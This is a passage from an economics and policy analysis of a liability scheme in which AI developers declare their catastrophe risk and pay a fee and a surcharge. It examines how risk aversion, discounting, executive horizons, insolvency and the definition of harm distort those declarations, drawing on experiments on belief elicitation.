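These differences make declarations misleading for comparing companies. A $200 billion developer that believes its risk is 2.1% declares 2.55%, the same as a $60 billion developer that believes its risk is 1%, so a regulator would rank the two as equally risky. If the regulator inspected every developer that declared more than 2%, it would inspect the $60 billion developer but not a $200 billion developer that also believes its risk is 1%.

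Overstating risk is expensive. By declaring 2.55%, the smaller developer adds $155 million to its fee and cuts its surcharge by $9.4 billion, a reduction worth only $93.6 million on average. Bearing risk is a further cost. Without compensation, this developer would pay up to $821 million for certain to avoid both charges, compared with $619 million for the $200 billion developer and $560.5 million for a risk-neutral one. A system that would earn $700 million before these charges is therefore worth building for the larger developer but not for the smaller one, even though both think it equally safe.

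### Whether companies are risk averse

A shareholder with stakes in a thousand companies loses little when one of them owes $46 billion, and would want each company to minimise its average cost. Managers acting for such shareholders would declare 1% if they believed the risk was 1%. This argument weakens if the catastrophe damages the whole economy. If it cut every investor's wealth by a third, a dollar would then be worth 1.5 times as much to them under logarithmic utility, and even fully diversified shareholders would want managers to declare 1.49%.

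Companies can also act as if they were risk averse even when their owners are not. After a catastrophe, a developer may have to raise money from wary investors on terms that make each dollar cost it $1.20. It then values each dollar cut from the surcharge at $1.20, so it declares 1.20% when its true risk is 1%. A company may also declare too much to avoid bankruptcy, which brings legal fees, cancelled contracts and the loss of engineers. A company with $45 billion cannot pay the $46.05 billion it would owe after honestly declaring 1%. Declaring 1.13% reduces the bill to $45 billion, at an average cost of less than $1 million. A company that has no hope of paying has an incentive to declare less than its true risk, because it can't lose more than its assets.

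Executives decide what risk to declare, and some hold most of their wealth in their employer's shares. An executive who would lose half her wealth in the catastrophe would declare 1.98% under logarithmic utility, even if the other shareholders wanted her to declare 1%. Stock options can reverse this effect because they are worthless after the share price has collapsed, so an executive paid mainly in options gains little from a smaller surcharge.

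Corporate behaviour gives some evidence of risk aversion. Companies buy property insurance, although insurers on average collect more than they pay out, and many hedge fuel prices and exchange rates. A company that cared only about its average profit would have less reason to do either, though some lenders require insurance, and insurers also provide inspections and claims handling. This evidence doesn't show whether the ratio for an AI developer would be nearer 1.05 or 2.5.

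### Smaller stakes

The simplest remedy is to shrink both charges, since risk aversion has little effect when a bill is small relative to a company's assets. If the scale of the schedule falls from $10 billion to $1 billion, the $60 billion developer declares 1.08% instead of 2.55%. But it would then lose only $14 million on average by declaring 0.1%, a tenth of what it would lose at the original scale. The regulator also can't shrink the compensation owed to victims. If that compensation is $10 billion, the developer declares 1.31% at the smaller scale, and about 1.20% even if the charges are merely symbolic.

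Armantier and Treich show that smaller payments do not always help. If a person has no wealth apart from the payments and her aversion to risk relative to wealth is constant, scaling the payments up or down leaves her report unchanged. They tested this in 2009 with 301 current and former students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso. For each of 30 events decided by two ten-sided dice, participants chose from a table of payments based on a quadratic scoring rule. The main version paid up to 4,000 CFA francs, or about $9. Another version paid ten times as much, with a top payment slightly above a graduate's monthly starting salary.

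The higher payments pulled the reports closer to 50%. Hypothetical payments produced less bias than the $9 version but more noise and more mistakes, such as rating a less likely event above a more likely one. Participants who received a bonus if the event occurred reported lower probabilities for likely events, as the theory predicts, though the effect was smaller than predicted. A developer would instead have to pay compensation if the event occurred, which should push its reports upward.

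Risk aversion explained only part of the distortion. Participants' answers were more distorted when the same probability was harder to work out, for example when it depended on the sum of the two dice. Armantier and Treich attribute this to ambiguity aversion, a dislike of uncertain odds. The risk from an AI system is far harder to calculate than a sum of dice, so a developer's declaration could be more distorted than one would predict from its assets alone.

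### Correcting the declaration afterwards

A regulator could leave the charges unchanged and correct the risks that developers declare. *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) develops such a correction, which also works for people who don't maximise expected utility. The experimenter first asks a person about events whose probabilities are known and records how her answers differ from those probabilities. When she later reports on an event of unknown probability, the experimenter uses that record to infer her belief from her report.

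The first step would fail with a company. To learn how a developer behaves when $46 billion is at stake, the regulator would have to stake $46 billion on a random event such as the spin of a wheel. A test with smaller sums would mostly fail to measure the risk aversion that matters. A developer that knew how the regulator would use the results could also exaggerate its risk aversion in the test, so that the later correction would make its system look safer.

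The regulator could instead assume a degree of risk aversion and apply the odds formula to the company's published assets, but a wrong assumption causes a large error for the smaller developer. If the $60 billion company believes the risk is 1% and has twice the risk aversion of logarithmic utility, it declares 4.32%, and a regulator that assumes logarithmic utility infers a belief of 2.1%. It would be more honest to infer a range. If risk aversion can be anywhere between zero and twice the logarithmic level, a company with $200 billion that declares 1.28% holds a belief between 0.78% and 1.28%. For a company with $60 billion that declares 2.55%, the range is 0.39% to 2.55%.

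### Paying in lottery tickets

*The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2010) describes a method that doesn't require measuring risk attitudes. It pays one of two fixed amounts, and the report affects only the chance of receiving the larger one. Anyone who prefers more money to less wants the highest chance of the larger amount, however risk averse she is. If a proper scoring rule sets that chance, she does best by reporting honestly.

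They compared the method with the ordinary quadratic rule in an experiment with 153 students at Hokkaido University in Japan. Each student knew the colours of the 100 balls in an urn and had to state the chance of drawing a particular colour. After ten practice rounds, each played one paid round under each rule. The root-mean-square error was about 10 percentage points with the lottery and 13 with the quadratic rule. More risk-averse students distorted their answers more under the quadratic rule but not under the lottery. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020) confirmed the lottery's advantage in a near replication that gave each student only one of the two rules.

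For an AI developer, the lottery would have to replace both the fee and the surcharge. Suppose the fixed penalty is $70 billion and the lowest permitted declaration is 0.1%. A developer that declares 1% would have a 0.14% chance of owing the penalty if no harm occurred and a 65.9% chance if it did. These odds reproduce the average charges of the running example. But about one in 700 developers that caused no harm would owe $70 billion because of a random draw, while the others would pay no fee. Legislatures are unlikely to accept that, and few companies could pay the penalty.

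The lottery also fails if the outcome affects the developer's finances in other ways. A $70 billion penalty hurts more if the developer also owes $10 billion in compensation, so a risk-averse developer would again overstate the risk. Hossain and Okui acknowledge this limit in a footnote. Armantier and Treich cite a proof by Karni and Safra that nobody can elicit beliefs without bias from a person whose stakes are hidden, even if her attitude to risk is known. A regulator can estimate a compensation bill, but it would have trouble observing what a catastrophe would cost a company in lost customers and future regulation.

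### When people understand the incentives

Even in the laboratory, the lottery method has a weakness that has little to do with risk aversion. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested the method on University of Pittsburgh undergraduates. In each of ten rounds, a computer picked a red or a blue urn, and the screen showed the chance of red, such as 3 in 10. The student's first task was to state that chance. The instructions said that an accurate answer would give the best chance of winning an $8 prize. Each version of the experiment had about 60 students, and the versions differed only in how much else the students learned about the payment rule.

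| What the students learned | False answers, all rounds | False answers when the chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning for every possible answer | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A verbal description of the rule, without figures | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only that accuracy was best | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Half of the students who saw no figures were truthful in all ten rounds, compared with 15% of those who saw the exact chances. In another version, students gradually learned the incentives from feedback after each round, and the share of false answers rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.1% in the last two. The students with full information also tended to err toward 50%, an answer that gave them a 75% chance of winning whichever urn the computer had picked. Moving toward 50% reduced their overall chance of winning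 very little. For example, a student who knew the chance was 80% and answered 70% lowered hers from 84% to 83%.

Individual risk attitudes did not predict who gave false answers, including in a further test of the quadratic rule, where full information raised the share of false answers from 25.6% to 39.2%. This conflicts with Hossain and Okui's finding on the quadratic rule and suggests that correcting for risk aversion would leave some of the error. Danz and colleagues estimate that difficulty in combining the two chances explains about a quarter of the false answers among fully informed students when the correct answer was not 50%. Another 37% came from some other feature of the incentives, perhaps because students wanted to do reasonably well in either case. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude that the most popular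 methods of eliciting beliefs discourage truthful reports in practice.

An AI company can afford to hire people to do the arithmetic, so the quarter due to miscalculation should mostly disappear, but the wish for similar results in either case may remain. Under the logarithmic schedule, that wish would push declarations up, as risk aversion does, because a higher declaration narrows the gap between the two outcomes. The experiment used chances between 20% and 80%, so the size of this effect at 1% is unknown. Hiding the figures improved the students' answers, but a regulator can't hide a schedule that is written into law.

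Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precise answers, such as whether a probability exceeds a cut-off, in exchange for stronger incentives. A regulator could ask developers to choose a band, such as 0.3% to 1% or 1% to 3%, and make choosing the wrong one clearly more expensive. Bands that wide would hide most of a rich company's overstatement, but a $60 billion developer with a compensation bill could still choose one band too high.

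### Insurance and charges scaled to assets

Insurance against the surcharge would protect risk-averse developers, but their declarations would then reflect the insurer's price rather than their own beliefs about the risk. Suppose an insurer charges 2 cents per dollar of surcharge covered. The developer can now protect itself either by buying cover or by raising its declaration. Raising the declaration costs less than 2 cents per dollar of surcharge avoided until the declaration reaches 2%, and more after that. The $60 billion developer therefore declares 2% and insures part of the remaining surcharge, whether it believes the risk is 1% or 1.5%. Armantier and Treich prove a similar result, that people who can bet on the event they are predicting give the same report over a whole range of beliefs.

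Scaling the charges to each company's assets is more promising. If the scale is 5% of assets, the $200 billion developer keeps its $10 billion schedule and the $60 billion developer gets a $3 billion schedule. With logarithmic utility and no compensation, both declare 1.28%. This is still too high, but companies with the same beliefs make the same declaration, so the regulator can compare them without measuring their attitudes to risk. The smaller company would lose $42 million on average by declaring 0.1%, which is more than it would lose under a $1 billion schedule. It would also pay less than its larger competitor for the same danger, which gives a large company a reason to move its riskiest system into a small subsidiary. To prevent this, the regulator would have to count the parent company's assets as well.

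## Why developers with short horizons declare too little

A developer pays the fee when it makes its declaration, but it may not owe the surcharge until years later. A dollar due in five years matters less to a company than a dollar due today, because the company can use the money in the meantime. The discount factor, δ, is the weight the developer gives today to a dollar payable when harm occurs. At a discount rate of 20% a year and with harm five years away, δ is 1/1.2⁵, or about 0.40. The surcharge then looks small next to the fee, so the developer declares less risk than it believes there is.

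### The discounted declaration

A risk-neutral developer that discounts the future expects to pay, in today's money,

f(d) + δ·p·L(d).

This is the earlier cost formula with δ·p in place of p. The developer therefore behaves exactly like a patient one whose belief is δ·p, and under a truthful schedule it declares

d = δ·p.

The result holds for every truthful schedule, so switching from the logarithmic pair to the quadratic one would not help. In the running example, a developer that believes the risk is 1% declares 0.40%. This cuts its fee by $59.8 million and raises the surcharge by $9.1 billion. The higher surcharge costs it $91.2 million on average, but because that cost falls five years from now, the developer values it at $36.6 million today and by its own estimate gains $23.2 million.

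If the harm could come at any time, δ is an average over the possible dates. If harm is equally likely in each of the next ten years, δ is about 0.42 at the same discount rate. Discounting also weakens the incentive to improve safety. Cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points saves the impatient developer $2.2 million in today's money, compared with $4.6 million for a patient one.

Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that discounting generally makes any proper scoring rule improper if the payment date depends on the outcome. The direction of the error depends on which outcome pays first. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, people earn reputation points soon after an event happens or, if it never happens, after a deadline. A forecaster who wants her points early therefore has an incentive to overstate the chance of the event. Hoga and Lehmann used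 forecasts from 202 active users to compare 798 such questions with 775 whose answers came on a scheduled date. For events that happened 30% of the time, their fitted model gives an average forecast of 36.4% on the questions that could resolve early and 32.9% on those with a scheduled date.

This suggests that people respond to the timing of rewards even when only points are at stake, but discounting may not explain the whole gap. At the average horizon of 227 days, the discount rate would have to be at least 28% a year to produce the gap. Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that a mental bias could produce the same pattern. They think such a bias is unlikely because forecasts were too low when a question asked whether something would *not* happen. But people who sincerely overrate the chance of sudden events would make that error too.

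### The firm's cost of capital

Companies have short horizons partly because they demand high returns on their investments. *Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2023) collected the figures that managers gave in calls with investors between 2002 and 2021, for about 2,500 companies in 20 countries. On average, companies put their cost of capital at 8.4% but used a discount rate of 15.7% to judge investments. If harm is five years away, a developer that believes the risk is 1% would declare 0.67% when discounting at 8.4%, and 0.48% at 15.7%.

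Part of the gap exists because many companies leave overhead costs out of their project calculations and demand a higher return to compensate. In *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (2025), a later summary of their research, Gormsen and Huber put the average gap at 3 percentage points. They find larger gaps at companies with financial constraints, unusual risks of their own or little competition.

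Most large companies discount everything at a single rate, although in principle a possible surcharge and a new factory should be discounted at different rates because they carry different risks. The software company Intuit told analysts in 2014 that its capital cost about 9 to 9.5% and that it required a 15% return. A developer with the same figures would declare about 0.64% if it discounted at its cost of capital, and about 0.50% if it discounted at its required return.

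Developers' finances differ enough to affect comparisons between them. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026 (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026), and its share offering in November raised another $81.3 billion. It has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases. OpenAI reported more than $130 billion on its balance sheet and has committed to around $750 billion of computing (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, 2026). But it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round in December, and it has no rating from the main credit agencies, which can make borrowing more expensive (Exame, *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões*, 2026).

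If two developers hold the same belief about their risk, the one that finds it harder to raise money will declare the lower risk and look safer. The sums are small, however. OpenAI was on course to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, and at that rate the $59.8 million saved by declaring 0.40% would last about half a day.

### Managers who expect to leave

The executives who choose the declaration may not expect to be there when the surcharge falls due. Suppose an executive has a 25% chance of leaving each year, and that leaving frees her from any share in the surcharge. She has a 24% chance of still being there after five years. With the 20% discount rate as well, she gives the surcharge a weight of about 0.095, so she declares a risk of 0.095% when she believes it is 1%. Her shareholders would want her to declare 0.40% if they discount at the same rate, and her choice costs them $27 million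 in today's money.

An executive who owns shares still bears some of the later charges, because the price at which she sells should reflect what the company may owe. But investors don't know how large the developer thinks the risk is. If they believe its declaration, they will expect total charges of $560.5 million after a declaration of 1% and only $79 million after one of 0.1%. An executive who plans to sell before any harm occurs would then want the lowest declaration the law allows. For a company worth a trillion dollars, the difference is about 0.05% of the share price, so the charges alone would give her little reason to declare less. The news of a high declaration could move the price much more.

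Edmans (2019), in *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, gives two reasons why it is hard to show that such incentives lead managers to neglect the long term. First, a company's circumstances shape both its pay contracts and its decisions, so a correlation between the two is weak evidence that pay caused the decisions. Second, even if pay did cause a decision, that decision may not have reduced the company's long-run value.

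Two studies deal fairly well with the first difficulty. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2012) examined quarters in which large amounts of a chief executive's equity vested, leaving her free to sell the shares or exercise the options. The equity had been granted several years earlier, so current investment opportunities are unlikely to have determined when it vested. A one-standard-deviation increase in vesting was associated with a fall in investment growth equal to 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets. Companies also gave more optimistic earnings guidance in those quarters.

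*Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* (Ladika and Sautner, 2019) studies a change in accounting rules that led hundreds of companies to let executives exercise their options immediately. The rule reached companies at different times, depending on when their financial years ended, so the timing was close to random. After the change, chief executives cut investment and reported higher short-term earnings. According to a summary of the paper, they also exercised 65% more options over the following year and sold most of the shares. Some of the cancelled investments may have been wasteful, so the second difficulty remains. But a declaration fee, like research spending, lowers profits now for a later benefit, and a manager who cuts research to lift this year's earnings may well declare less risk to reduce the fee.

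At Anthropic, most shareholders must wait up to 180 days after the listing before they can sell all their shares, and the co-founders up to 365 days. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, as Dina (2026) also reports in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*. These waits are much shorter than the five years in the example. OpenAI has moved its listing to 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). In December its president, Greg Brockman, told staff that going public would bring closer scrutiny of its business results, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026).

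Anthropic's ownership structure, by contrast, prevents impatient shareholders from replacing the management. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that a company controlled by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while a trust with no financial interest elects most of the board. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reproduces a message from the day of the listing in which chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make systems safe and not to bend to business pressure. Unlike the voting rules, that promise isn't binding, so keeping it is up to the people who made it.

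### A race that ends before the harm

A developer may also expect to have won or lost its market before any harm arrives. Brockman told staff in a memo that most projects should pay off in about six months, and that two years in AI is like infinity. A company that looked only six months ahead when weighing the surcharge would ignore harm five years away and declare as little as possible. The memo was about products, though, and a company might think differently about a debt of $46 billion.

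Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals deciding whether to deploy a powerful AI system first. The first to deploy pays a cost I and wins a prize V if the system is safe, which has probability π. If the system is unsafe, both rivals suffer the same loss. Since a developer that waits suffers that loss anyway when its rival's system fails, the size of the loss drops out of its decision. When the winner takes everything, it deploys as soon as V exceeds I/π. A liability that falls only on the company that deployed does not cancel in this way, and raises the threshold to

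[I + (1 − π)·liability]/π.

At a 1% risk, a surcharge of $46.05 billion raises the prize needed to justify deployment by about $465 million. That is small in a race for a trillion-dollar market, and Tan accepts that a developer may still rationally deploy if losing the race would leave it with nothing. The shared loss cancels out only if the rival would deploy an equally dangerous system while the developer waits. If waiting made the rival wait too, the loss would count again.

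A race of this kind makes a developer more willing to deploy, but once it has decided to do so, it still wants the cheapest combination of fee and surcharge. The race distorts the declaration only if the developer thinks it may no longer exist when the surcharge falls due. If it sees a 50% chance of having failed within five years, the weight it gives the surcharge falls from 0.40 to 0.20, and it declares a risk of 0.20%. But the relevant chance is the chance of failure in cases where its system goes on to cause a catastrophe. This may be lower than the overall chance, because a widely used system can do more damage and also earns more money. Investors who fear failure also demand higher returns, which raises the discount rate, so applying a separate chance of failure as well could count the same danger twice.

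### Impatience and risk aversion together

Risk aversion raises declarations and discounting lowers them. When a developer pays the fee now and may owe the surcharge in a later period, the two effects multiply:

d = δ·p·R,

where R is the marginal utility of money after harm divided by its marginal utility when the developer pays the fee. R multiplies the probability here, whereas the ratio in the previous section multiplied the odds, because the fee now reduces only the developer's present wealth. The next table again uses logarithmic utility and a belief of 1%, leaves out compensation, and assumes that the developer's assets would stay the same over the five years if no harm occurred.

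| Assets | Declaration when both charges fall due together | Declaration with the surcharge five years later, at a 20% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1.05% | 0.43% |
| $200 billion | 1.28% | 0.54% |
| $77 billion | 2.01% | 1.00% |
| $60 billion | 2.55% | 1.39% |

The $77 billion developer declares what it believes only because its fear of the surcharge happens to offset its impatience. A regulator that sees a declaration of 1% cannot tell whether it is truthful. A patient, risk-neutral developer would declare 1% if it believed the risk was 1%, an impatient one if it believed 2.5%, a patient $60 billion developer with logarithmic utility if it believed only 0.23%, and the executive with a weight of 0.095 if she believed 10.5%.

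The regulator can't separate δ from p by redesigning the schedule, because the developer's choice depends on them only through their product. A patient developer that believes its risk is 0.4% and an impatient one that believes its risk is 1% will respond identically to any fee and surcharge with this timing. The risk-aversion factor, R, is easier to remove because it approaches one as the charges shrink. But if the regulator cuts the scale to $1 billion for this purpose, the $60 billion developer's declaration falls from 1.39% to 0.44%, which is further from the truth.

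### Interest on the surcharge

The regulator could add interest to the surcharge until the developer pays it. If the interest rate equals the developer's discount rate, the interest cancels the discounting and the developer declares its real belief. At 20% a year, the surcharge for a declaration of 1% rises from $46.05 billion to $114.6 billion after five years, which fewer companies could pay.

This remedy requires knowing the developer's discount rate, which is private, as Hoga and Lehmann point out. If the regulator charges 8.4% interest, the average cost of capital in Gormsen and Huber's data, and the developer discounts at 15.7%, the average discount rate in the same data, the developer declares 0.72%. If the regulator charges 20% and the developer discounts at 10%, it declares about 1.5%. The regulator could ask companies for their rates, or take them from calls with investors, but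 a company that knew the purpose would have a reason to report a low rate. Interest at the company's rate also doesn't correct for executives who expect to leave. Offsetting a weight of 0.095 would take a surcharge of $483 billion.

### Paying both charges on the same day

Collecting the fee in arrears is more promising, because the regulator doesn't need to know the discount rate. If the developer pays both the fee and any surcharge on one date, say five years after the declaration, it discounts them equally and declares what it believes. An executive who may leave before that date would escape both charges, so expecting to leave no longer gives her a reason to declare too little. Hoga and Lehmann consider a single fixed date the best option for most kinds of forecasting, but note that a distant date may leave forecasters indifferent to the result.

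The fee and the surcharge both have to wait until the end of the period the declaration covers. Suppose that period is ten years and the developer pays the fee at the end, but owes the surcharge as soon as harm occurs. If harm is equally likely in each year and the discount rate is 20%, a developer that believes the risk is 1% would declare 2.6%. This is the same situation as that of the Metaculus forecasters, for whom payment comes earlier if the event happens.

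Delaying the charges also weakens the incentive to declare honestly. Declaring 0.1% instead of 1% costs a patient developer $140 million on average. If both charges fall due in five years, that loss is worth $56 million today to a company that discounts at 20%, and the executive who may leave treats it as a loss of $13 million. The inspections and bad press that follow a high declaration would still come immediately. The regulator would also have to make sure that the company can pay when the charges fall due, perhaps by requiring a bond.

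### More frequent declarations

With monthly declarations, a developer that caused harm would owe the surcharge within weeks of paying that month's fee, so discounting would hardly matter. At a discount rate of 20% a year, half a month's delay reduces a declaration of 1% to 0.99%. Monthly declarations help only if the harm and the payment both follow quickly. If courts take five years to decide whether the system caused the damage, the discount factor δ is again 0.40, even if the developer declares every month.

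Harm that develops slowly creates another problem. Suppose a developer publishes a model that anyone can copy, and believes there is a 1% chance that someone will use it to cause a catastrophe in the fifth year. If each declaration covers only harm in the coming month, the developer can honestly declare zero for four years, so the regulator learns of the danger long after it could have stopped the release. If the first declaration instead covers all later harm from the model, the developer pays the fee five years before any surcharge and again declares 0.40%.

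### Deferred pay and clawback

A company can lengthen its executives' horizons by holding back part of their pay for several years and by reserving the right to reclaim it after they leave (clawback). In the example, clawback would remove the effect of departure and raise the declaration from 0.095% to 0.40%. The rest of the gap comes from discounting, which clawback doesn't change.

The amount of deferred pay an executive loses after a catastrophe must depend on the declaration. Suppose she would lose all $20 million of her deferred pay after any catastrophe. She would have a reason to prevent one, but no reason to declare a risk of 1% instead of 0.1%, because she would lose the same amount either way. Her contract could instead make her bear a thousandth of the company's fee and surcharge, both deducted from her deferred pay on the same date. Declaring 1% would then cost her $100,000 whether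 or not harm occurred, and another $46 million if it did. Few executives would have enough deferred pay to cover both amounts, and those who did would probably overstate the risk. For example, an executive with a fortune of $100 million and logarithmic utility who believed the risk was 1% would declare 1.68%.

The vesting studies give some reason to expect deferral to work, since executives invested less when they could access their shares and options sooner. They also suggest that even a five-year deferral becomes less effective as the release date approaches, because an executive who is about to receive her shares has the same reason to raise the share price as one who never had to wait. Staggering the release dates, or continuing the deferral after she leaves, would spread this incentive out so that it did not all affect a single declaration.

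## What triggers the surcharge and whether it can be collected

A developer weighs the surcharge by its own chance of having to pay it, which can be much lower than the chance of a catastrophe. A court may find that the harm was too small to trigger the surcharge or had another cause. The developer may run out of money, and after the worst catastrophes nobody would be left to collect.

### Which harms count

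The declaration and the surcharge have to refer to the same event, so the law must define a catastrophe before anyone can declare its probability. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, defines it as 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage. California's statute on frontier developers, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or the same $1 billion of property damage.

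A developer could honestly declare 1% under one definition and 2% under the other. Vague terms cause a similar problem, since two companies that agree about the chance of a blackout may disagree about whether it would be a "significant disruption". The model bill also adds up deaths, injuries and property damage over twelve months, so a hundred scattered deaths among the users of a popular chatbot would count as a catastrophe, and a declaration might mostly reflect that risk. A regulator that wants to know about engineered pandemics should ask about them separately.

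Any threshold gives the parties a reason to dispute the damage estimate. A developer that declared 1% would owe no surcharge for $990 million of damage but $46.05 billion for $1.01 billion. The regulator could phase the surcharge in, for example from nothing at $500 million to the full amount at $1.5 billion. The cheapest declaration would then be a weighted probability, in which a $1 billion loss counts as half a catastrophe.

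The rule must also assign harm that appears years after release to one declaration. The model bill lets victims sue up to six years after they discover an injury or should have discovered it. For open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, it covers harm within five years of release. If a developer declares every year, harm in the fourth year could count against its first declaration or its fourth. The developer would declare less risk in the first because it discounts a surcharge that is years away, but the fourth comes too late to affect the release. The first is the better choice for a model that can't be recalled once released.

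### Whose system caused it

A catastrophe may involve a user who misused a model, a company that adapted it and the developer that trained it. The model bill makes every frontier developer in that chain strictly liable unless its contribution was too remote. Victims can collect the full amount from any one of these developers, which can then recover shares from the others. The bill exempts deployers and users, though other laws still apply to them. A developer that releases open weights is liable for reasonably foreseeable harm from any later deployment or modified version.

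Developers can share compensation in this way, but not the surcharge. If a developer expects to pay only half of its surcharge and its fee isn't halved too, it declares a risk of 0.5% when it believes the risk is 1%. Each developer in the chain should therefore owe the whole surcharge for its own declaration.

Mistakes about cause distort declarations too. Let q be the chance that a court traces a catastrophe to the system that caused it, and e the chance that a court blames a developer whose system caused none. The cheapest declaration is

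d = q·p + e·(1 − p).

With q at 60% and e at 0.1%, a developer that believes the risk is 1% declares about 0.7%, because it declares its chance of owing the surcharge. A developer whose model leaves few traces therefore looks safer than an equally dangerous rival.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) compares three ways to trigger a payment after an AI disaster. Court judgments are accurate but slow. Measurable events, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above some limit, allow faster payment, but events that reliably indicate a catastrophe are hard to choose. A trigger based on losses across the whole industry avoids disputes about which company was responsible. But each developer would then declare the chance of an industry-wide loss, so the regulator would learn nothing about individual systems. AI Frontiers also suggests a combination, in which a measurable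 event moves money into escrow and a court later confirms liability. That would suit a surcharge, since a company might otherwise spend the money or fail before the trial ended.

No surcharge trigger covers every harm. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a company that publishes details of its system and so prompts rivals to release theirs carelessly. Nobody could plausibly sue the first company for the harm a rival's system then causes.

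### What one catastrophe proves

An honest developer can be unlucky, so a single catastrophe is weak evidence that a declaration of 0.1% was too low. Suppose that nine out of ten developers declaring 0.1% are right and the tenth knows that its risk is 1%. If one of them causes a catastrophe, the chance that it was the dishonest one is

(0.1 × 1%) / (0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.1%) = 53%.

A court that inferred dishonesty from the catastrophe alone would be wrong almost half the time. More catastrophes would settle the question, because if 100 systems each had a 0.1% risk, the chance of two or more catastrophes among them would be about 1 in 200. But no regulator would want to wait for that evidence, and a single catastrophe can refute only a declaration of exactly zero risk.

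This is why the surcharge has to follow a published schedule rather than depend on a finding of dishonesty. Requiring proof of dishonesty would also weaken the incentive. Suppose a developer believes its risk is 1% and would owe the surcharge only if investigators found proof that it had understated the risk. It puts the chance of such proof at 10%. Declaring 1% would cost it $100 million in fees. Declaring 0.1% would cost $10 million in fees and $69 million in expected surcharge, so it would save about $21 million by lying.

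### When the company can't pay

Let W be what the company has left after compensating victims, counted before it pays its fee. A developer that declares zero pays no fee and loses W if harm occurs, so its expected cost is p·W. An honest developer that can pay its surcharge expects to pay $10 billion × p·(1 − ln p). Declaring zero is therefore cheaper whenever

W < $10 billion × (1 − ln p).

At a belief of 1%, the threshold is about $56 billion, which is $10 billion more than the surcharge for declaring that belief honestly. A company with $50 billion left could pay the $46.05 billion it would owe after declaring 1%. But declaring zero would still cost it less on average, at $500 million compared with $560.5 million for declaring 1%.

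| Developer's belief | Surcharge after an honest declaration | W below which declaring zero is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $23.0 billion | $33.0 billion |
| 1% | $46.1 billion | $56.1 billion |
| 0.1% | $69.1 billion | $79.1 billion |
| 0.01% | $92.1 billion | $102.1 billion |

Safer developers need more money left for the surcharge to keep them honest, because a lower declaration carries a larger surcharge. With $40 billion left, a developer that believes its risk is 10% declares it truthfully, but one that believes its risk is 1% declares zero. A minimum declaration of 0.1% would help little, because the second developer would still need about $55 billion to declare honestly.

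Larger catastrophes also leave a developer less money to pay the surcharge. A developer with $130 billion, roughly what OpenAI has reported on its balance sheet, would have $120 billion left after compensating $10 billion of harm, but only $30 billion after compensating $100 billion. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. No developer could pay any surcharge after a disaster as costly as the pandemic.

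Scaling the charges to the company's assets, which makes risk-averse declarations easier to compare, would also help here. With a scale of $2.5 billion instead of $10 billion, a developer with $20 billion left would declare its risk honestly whenever it believed the risk was at least 0.1%. But it would lose only $35 million on average by declaring 0.1% when it believed 1%.

Friedman proposes that other AI companies cover whatever the responsible company can't pay, in proportion to their own riskiness. This would help victims and give the companies a reason to monitor one another. It wouldn't make the responsible company more honest, because that company would still lose no more than it owns. Friedman would estimate riskiness from computing power, model size and AI revenue. Basing each company's share on its declaration instead would give every company another reason to understate its risk.

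### Bonds, insurance and extinction

A bond is money that the developer sets aside before release and forfeits if the surcharge falls due. It keeps the company from losing that money or paying it out to shareholders first, but it doesn't add to the company's assets. A developer that believes its risk is 1% would have to set aside about $56 billion. If tying up that money costs 5% a year, the bond costs $2.8 billion a year, five times the expected fee and surcharge.

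Investors could put up the money instead by buying catastrophe bonds. In the scheme AI Frontiers describes, they receive a high yield but lose their capital if a specified disaster happens. By the proposal's estimates, five large developers each paying about $10 million a year could support $350 million to $500 million of collateral at first, and perhaps $3 billion to $5 billion within years. The initial amount is about 1% of the surcharge in the running example.

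Conventional insurers can't cover it either. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil puts the largest current policies at around $10 billion. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, insurers could offer explicit AI cover in the billions by 2030, but only if they build shared data and standards.

A developer that had to insure its whole surcharge would declare the insurer's estimate of the risk instead of its own, as with voluntary cover. The regulator might prefer the insurer's estimate. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that the most successful developers are probably those that most underestimate the risk, and that compulsory insurance would correct for this. But the regulator could work out the insurer's estimate from the premium without asking for a declaration.

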